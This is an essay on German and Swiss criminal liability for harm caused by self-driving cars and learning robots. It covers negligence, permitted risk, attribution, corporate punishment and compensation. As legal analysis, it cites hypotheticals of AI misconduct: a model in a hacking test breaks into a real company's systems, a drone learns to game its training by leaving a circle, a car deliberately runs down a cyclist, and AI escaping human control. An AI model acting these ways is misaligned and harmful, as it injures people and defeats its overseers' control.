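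Gless and Weigend would also hold makers of bicycles and vacuum cleaners to stricter standards than makers of self-driving cars, because bicycles and vacuum cleaners are technologically simpler (p. 585). A bicycle maker can find and remove nearly every dangerous fault, which explains the stricter standard better than benefit alone, since bicycles are also very useful. This suggests that the test also depends on how far the maker can control the danger, which Beck lists as a separate factor (p. 47).

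The car that stops is a convenient example, because stopping is often the safest response when a car can't interpret its situation. A car that misses a give-way sign is a harder case, and Gleß and Weigend do not say how many missed signs would be too many. If the car behaves harmfully outside very rare situations or gross misuse, the maker must stop selling it and, if necessary, recall it (p. 585).

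The 2016 article supports the case for tolerance by noting that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, mostly through human error (p. 430). Yet it also seems to tighten the rule on withdrawal. If a new car has isolated malfunctions that improper handling or outside interference cannot explain, and reprogramming does not solve the problem, the producer must take it off the market (p. 434). These two ideas conflict, because a model that occasionally misreads a sign for no discoverable reason might still injure far fewer cyclists than human drivers do, and withdrawing it would then lead to more deaths. Gless and colleagues do not discuss this case.

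In 2014 Gleß and Weigend named a new justification, the "socially adequate use" of intelligent agents, as one legal way to limit liability (p. 591). In 2016 they and Silverman expressed doubts about it, because it might be difficult to explain to a victim that the harm was justified and that the victim must therefore bear it (p. 434, n. 70). They preferred to say that an operator who meets the reduced standard has fulfilled the duty of care. The operator goes unpunished in either case, but the second explanation does not imply that the cyclist's injury was rightful.

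Fateh-Moghadam agrees that permitted risks must stay free of punishment, but gives a more basic reason. Someone who does only what the law allows has not disappointed any legal expectation, so there is no broken norm for punishment to reaffirm. This rules out criminal liability without fault, however useful it may be in civil law (pp. 881–882). Lawmakers could still punish creating a danger before anyone is hurt, but only in particular fields. Fateh-Moghadam's examples are a ban on autonomous weapons and an offence of selling autonomous care robots without special approval (p. 883).

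### Judges or lawmakers

Gleß and Weigend describe two ways to set the limits of permitted risk. Parliament could enact a flexible clause, for instance one that allows a "development risk", and leave judges to apply it after an accident. Or it could fix the limits in advance, by statute or regulation, for different types of agent and different uses. They prefer the second method, although it is more laborious, because they argue that criminal law should be definite and that a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept. Makers could then work without fearing unpredictable criminal consequences and would still have an incentive to contain the risks they can control (p. 591).

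The 2016 article drops this preference and says only that each society must decide which risks to exempt (p. 436). Beck's discussion of technical standards gives another reason to keep the preference. Courts often treat industrial norms as evidence of what careful people do, but few such norms exist for learning systems, and companies' internal guidelines mainly reflect the companies' interests. She calls for a transparent debate about where the advantages of autonomous systems outweigh the dangers (p. 47).

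Legislators have since written much law on automated driving. In 2017 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an approved system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances require it. Fateh-Moghadam cites these provisions as an example of the standards that could guide negligence law (p. 884). The provisions help the driver in the give-way case, because a car that has misread a sign does not detect the error and will not prompt the driver to take over. A driver who was lawfully looking elsewhere therefore has a good defence.

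A second amendment, in 2021, allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside, and the vehicle must obey traffic rules by itself. Since March 2025, Switzerland has allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel while an approved motorway pilot is running, provided they remain ready to take over. It also allows driverless vehicles on approved routes if a control centre supervises them.

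The EU's AI Act adds little for cars, because it leaves most of their technical requirements to the separate law on vehicle approval. It sets no limit for armed drones, because it excludes systems used solely for military purposes. For other high-risk systems, it requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These requirements are much like the *Lederspray* rules, but they are duties under regulatory law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to impose non-criminal fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

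None of these laws fixes a criminal standard of care. A breach of the German rules is strong evidence of negligence, and compliance will help a defendant. But no provision sets how often an approved car may misread a sign, or rules out convicting a maker who followed every rule. If the car injures the cyclist, a judge must still decide whether the maker was careful enough. Gleß and Weigend wanted rules for particular machines and uses in order to settle how much care is required. Lawmakers have made such rules but have not settled that question.

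A case that doesn't involve cars shows how the negligence test works and how little conduct it may cover. Suppose a company tests how well an AI model can hack. The company tells the model that its targets are simulated, but someone has mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model breaks into another company's computers.

A court applying Gleß and Weigend's test would easily find the attack foreseeable, because giving a model a hacking task and an open connection creates a quite specific danger that it will attack a real system. The benefit of security testing would excuse the open connection only if careful checks could not have found it. German prosecutors could probably still not charge anyone with negligence. The German offences of data espionage, data alteration and computer sabotage all require intent, and testers who believed that the targets were simulated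 did not intend to break into real ones. Negligence would matter only if the intrusion had injured or killed someone, for example by disabling hospital equipment.

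## Does the machine's own decision relieve the people behind it?

A careless developer is guilty of negligent bodily injury only if the injury also counts as the developer's doing, a requirement German lawyers call objective attribution. Suppose a developer trains a self-driving car only on pictures of clean road signs, and the car misreads a dirty give-way sign and hits a cyclist. The developer could admit that the training was poor but still argue that the car itself decided to drive on. Gless and Weigend ask whether "the machine is to blame" in such a case (p. 586), and they discuss three arguments that an operator might use.

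### When someone else acts intentionally

Under an older doctrine, the bar on recourse (*Regressverbot*), liability stops at the last person who committed an intentional offence and does not extend to someone who carelessly made that offence possible. Most German scholars now reject a general bar, because two people can be responsible for the same result independently of each other (p. 586). The doctrine would not help the developer today anyway, since no court can hold the car liable for an intentional offence.

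In a footnote, Gleß and Weigend cite a decision of the Federal Court of Justice on the Winnenden school shooting of 2009, in which a teenager killed fifteen people with his father's pistol. Someone who leaves a gun unsecured, against the rules, can be guilty of negligent homicide if another person foreseeably takes it and shoots somebody. The test, which is also useful for machines, is whether the killer brings about the very risk that the rules on storing guns are meant to prevent. A fatal shot meets this test, but if the killer had used the pistol as a club, the danger would have taken a different course, and the owner might not be liable for the death (p. 586, n. 106).

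### Machines as an ordinary risk of life

The developer might instead say that the collision was bad luck. German lawyers do not attribute harm to anyone if it comes from a general life risk, such as a branch that falls on someone walking through a forest in a storm. For a machine to count as such a risk, people would have to see it as a normal part of daily life, know its dangers and be able to adapt to them. In 2014, Gleß and Weigend thought physically dangerous agents were still too exceptional for this (p. 587).

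They judged software on the internet differently. People know that online shops and search engines may process their data in ways they can neither see nor control, and they go on ordering. Gless and Weigend therefore saw good reason to think that the "normal" risks of search engines to privacy and reputation were already part of life (p. 587). But this reasoning covers only people who use the service. Bettina Wulff could not avoid the risk the way a walker can avoid a forecast storm by staying at home, because she could not stop other people from typing her name into Google.

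Gless and Weigend expected that once driverless underground trains and cars were a familiar sight, their operators would be criminally liable only for avoidable errors of design or programming, and no longer for every malfunction that was foreseeable in general (p. 587). Nuremberg has run driverless underground trains since 2008, six years before the paper appeared, but they keep to a closed track and follow fixed rules, so they are not learning agents.

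By the end of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in a few American cities. In Germany, most such services were still trials with a safety driver on board at the start of 2026. Many German cyclists have never met a driverless car, while a cyclist in San Francisco meets them every day. A German court would find it hard to tell German cyclists that these cars are an ordinary risk of life, like branches falling in a storm.

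Even if the cars were common, the general life risk argument would not excuse a developer who used only clean signs, because that error was avoidable. A careful developer hardly needs the argument, since the danger that remains is a permitted risk. The argument matters mainly for machines of little social value, such as toys, whose makers can rely less on permitted risk. Whether a danger counts as a general life risk depends on how familiar it is, and a toy robot can become familiar without being useful. This is a reason to distrust the argument, because a company could make its product "normal" by selling a great many of them, and the people they injure would have had no say in it.

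The opening chapter of *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024), part of the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, also treats time as relevant, but does not rely on people getting used to the risk. According to the chapter, when somewhat unpredictable robots first appear, merely exposing people to one may reasonably be called negligent. In the long term, the chapter favours strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault, instead of punishing people just for developing and selling robots that learn. Licensing has the advantage that an authority must examine the risk before the public gets used to it.

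### The machine as an independent actor

The most ambitious argument is that the machine's own decision breaks the link between the operator and the injury. Gleß and Weigend do not find this far-fetched, since an injury caused by a self-driving car seems in a way to be something "the car itself" did. They add that a machine might break the link even if nobody could punish it. But they would call the harmful action autonomous only if people could ascribe to the machine an ability to form its own will, and in 2014 they saw no basis for that (p. 588).

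Gless and Weigend do not rule out that a machine's own decision could in future relieve the people behind it. Even then, they would let courts hold the negligent operator liable as long as agents themselves could not be punished. Otherwise responsibility would be so diffused between human and machine that criminal law could not respond to even the gravest injuries (p. 588).

This argument from consequences is odd as doctrine. If an agent's free decision made the injury the agent's doing and no longer the operator's, the lack of a suitable punishment for agents would not change that. The Winnenden gunman killed himself, so no court could punish him either, but nobody would say that his father's liability depended on that.

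The test from the gun case gives a better reason for much the same result. Developers have to train a car on dirty signs so that it will not miss them. If a badly trained car misses one, this is the danger that careful training should have prevented, whether or not the car has a will. The developer should then remain liable, even if someone finds a way to punish cars, just as a gun owner can be liable alongside a gunman who survives.

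The test can also lead to the opposite result. A future car might read signs badly because it was poorly trained, but also form a grudge against a particular cyclist and run him down on purpose. The poor training would have nothing to do with this attack, so it would be no reason to convict the developer, even if nobody could punish the car. Developers of such machines would presumably also have a duty to guard against deliberate attacks, so few of them would escape liability this way. Still, their liability would depend on which danger they had a duty to prevent, not on whether the machine can be punished.

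Gless has since put more weight on control. In a 2024 essay on the guilt of AI systems, which Schiemann (2025) summarises in her review *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz*, Gless argues that courts can attribute a robot's conduct to the person behind it only while that person still controls it. If AI systems escape human control, the only reproach left is that someone created an uncontrollable risk (p. 241 of the review). The 2014 article already made this reproach against the zoo director who let out the tiger. The reproach is weaker where the law allows people to create the risk.

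### Victims of "non-human conduct"

This refusal to accept that neither human nor machine is responsible seems to conflict with Gleß and Weigend's conclusion that society may have to accept some injured people as victims of non-human conduct (p. 590), since the reason nobody is punished makes no difference to the cyclist in hospital.

The two positions are compatible if the difference between them is whether anybody was careless. In the passage about machines with a will, the operator has been negligent and wants to blame the machine. Gless and Weigend can consistently refuse this and still spare an operator who took all the care the law required. Their use of the same argument to establish foreseeability (p. 582) is harder to defend, because at that point they have not yet asked whether the operator was careful. If the lack of a response were unacceptable in itself, it would also be unacceptable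 when the operator had been careful, and they could not accept it on page 590.

The number of victims without an offender may also grow. Gleß and Weigend expect that as robots become more versatile and more capable of learning, it will less often be possible to identify a particular design or programming error that could support a charge of negligence (p. 590).

### Is there a responsibility gap?

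German lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a gap in the law. Gless and Wohlers (2019), in *Subsumtionsautomat 2.0*, an essay mainly about artificial judges, explain why the question comes up with cars. Criminal duties on the road have mainly fallen on drivers, who are about to disappear (p. 147). If a driverless car ignores a give-way sign and hits a cyclist, the police may have no obvious suspect, because there is no driver to suspect. Gless and Wohlers leave open whether a gap results.

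Weigend is more definite in his 2024 chapter, and gives two reasons why investigators will not always find a guilty person. Many people in different firms contribute to a machine, so it can be hard to locate the fault, let alone whoever caused it. And a machine that teaches itself may react in ways that nobody could predict even with every precaution (p. 74). He retells the case of a drone that trainers wanted to keep inside a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and someone carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, because someone would then carry it back (p. 74, n. 4).

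The first reason concerns cases where somebody made a culpable mistake but the prosecution cannot identify who. In the second kind of case there may be no culpable mistake at all, and then it is doubtful whether "gap" is the right word, because criminal law is not supposed to find an offender for every misfortune. The drone's behaviour surprised people, yet in hindsight the training method made that behaviour likely, which shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of case apart.

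Quarck finds that makers, programmers and users who have met their duties of care will usually go unpunished. He considers this gap intolerable, and his case for punishing strong AI depends on it. Spilgies objects that Quarck does not discuss the many doubts about whether the gap exists, or ask how often it would matter in practice, although Quarck rates the risk of wrong decisions by strong AI as low. Spilgies also criticizes Quarck's lack of interest in alternatives to punishment, such as technical compliance or restorative procedures, in which the people affected deal with the harm among themselves (p. 238 of the review).

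Spilgies lists Ziemann, Lohmann, Schäfer and Wohlers among the doubters but does not give their reasons. According to Schiemann's summary of his chapter in the same 2024 volume, Wohlers thinks that AI is still far from being an actor responsible for its own conduct, and that there is no good reason to punish it now or in the foreseeable future. He considers it more appropriate to re-examine the rules for attributing harm to the people who use AI and, if necessary, to change them (pp. 241–242 of the review). In a book of almost 600 pages, Schäfer tests how well existing criminal law deals with manufacturers whose deep neural networks cause harm (Schiemann 2025, review *Milan Schäfer*).

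According to Schiemann (2026), in *Lisa Möllenbeck*, even Möllenbeck, who wants a criminal law for machines, accepts that a machine's responsibility becomes an issue only if no natural person is responsible. This order supports Wohlers, because better rules of attribution could remove much of the need for such a law. Some need would remain, because the guilt principle forbids Germany to convict a careful person under any rules of attribution.

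Göhler (2020) accepts this remainder. She proposes limiting the criminal liability of individual users, which would shift part of the risk onto society. She expects other legal measures to close any emerging gap better than criminal law alone.

### Punishing the company

In 2014, Gleß and Weigend saw little point in punishing the machine as an indirect response to human failings, because courts could punish the careless operators directly and just as effectively (p. 589). This works only if courts can identify those operators. Ten years later, Weigend doubted that they always could, and considered holding the company responsible.

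Weigend rejects the comparison with corporations that lawyers often use to argue for punishing robots. Many countries punish corporations, which have no body or conscience either. But a corporation can make free decisions through its statutory organs, its managers can be deterred from further offences, and it can compensate victims and reform the way it works. A robot can do none of this, although people may improve it by reprogramming or retraining (p. 78). Weigend therefore proposes to punish the corporation for harm done by its robots.

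Lawyers justify corporate punishment in two main ways. Some treat the acts of certain decision-makers as the company's own. Weigend finds this unsuitable for robots, because a robot makes no blameworthy decision that could be passed on to the company. Others blame the company for organising itself badly, which fits better. A company that uses robots without making sure that they work properly is badly organised, and nobody is better placed than the company to limit and supervise what its robots teach themselves (pp. 82–83). Without such liability, companies might also replace employees with robots to escape punishment (p. 83).

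Weigend requires that the company controlled the robot, including the power to modify it or switch it off, and benefited from its work. There must also be proof of at least negligence, such as poor training or an unmonitored learning process, and the harm must have been preventable with proper diligence (pp. 84–85). He wants a separate statute, which would also have to settle whether the designer, manufacturer, programmer, seller or corporate owner is responsible for a car. The special rules would apply only if nobody could trace the malfunction to a particular human source, for example because experts could not explain it or because the car had taught itself something unforeseeable (pp. 85–86).

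Under these conditions, the proposal can fill only part of the gap. It would help where a company plainly neglected its testing and no one can say which of forty engineers was at fault, but not where the company did everything it should have done and the car still learned something dangerous. Weigend accepts this limit. He rejects strict criminal liability because it would discourage useful inventions, and he mentions insurance as an alternative to punishing companies (p. 84).

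Germany could not adopt the proposal without first changing its approach to companies. A bill on corporate sanctions, with what Weigend calls "semi-criminal features", lapsed without a vote when parliament's term ended in autumn 2021, because the governing coalition could not agree on it (pp. 79–80). German authorities can fine a company administratively if its leading managers commit offences or culpably fail to prevent offences by employees (p. 81, n. 36). Neither ground covers a robot's malfunction if no human has committed an offence.

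Critics of corporate punishment object that a company has no conscience to appeal to and that fines harm shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. Weigend concedes that the practice is based more on crime prevention than on consistent theory, and leaves the choice to politics (pp. 80–81).

Swiss politicians have made that choice. In the preface to *Schuldgrundsatz* (2024), Wohlers and Seelmann note that most lawyers in Germany still disagree with most in Switzerland about whether a company can be guilty (p. V). Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes a company liable for an offence committed in the course of its business if the company's poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the offence to a particular person. This rule already covers the engineer who cannot be traced, but it requires that someone committed an offence, so it does not cover a machine that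 went wrong without anyone's fault.

### Paying for the harm

An injured cyclist needs compensation whether or not anyone is punished. Gleß and Weigend suggest insurance or strict civil liability where criminal liability is restricted (p. 584). They also think the agent itself could be made liable under civil law, with claims paid by its own insurance or a liability fund (p. 589).

Germany had most of this for cars long before 2014. The keeper of a car must pay for injuries it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong, and must carry insurance to cover them. This applies whether a person or a computer was driving. The cyclist at the junction can therefore expect compensation, and any remaining gap is about blame.

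The new EU Product Liability Directive strengthens claims against manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. The directive expressly treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for injured people to prove the defect or its link to the injury, they need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer disproves it.

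A criminal court could not do the same, because it must acquit if it has reasonable doubts. The directive thus helps with the opaque machines that make negligence so hard to prove. But manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which may be true of some things that a machine teaches itself.

A cyclist hit by a car can still claim from the keeper's insurer. German law has no comparable general rule for the keeper of a robot, so a patient injured by a care robot may have no claim if the defect was undiscoverable and the staff were careful. Strict liability or a fund would make the greatest difference in a case like this.
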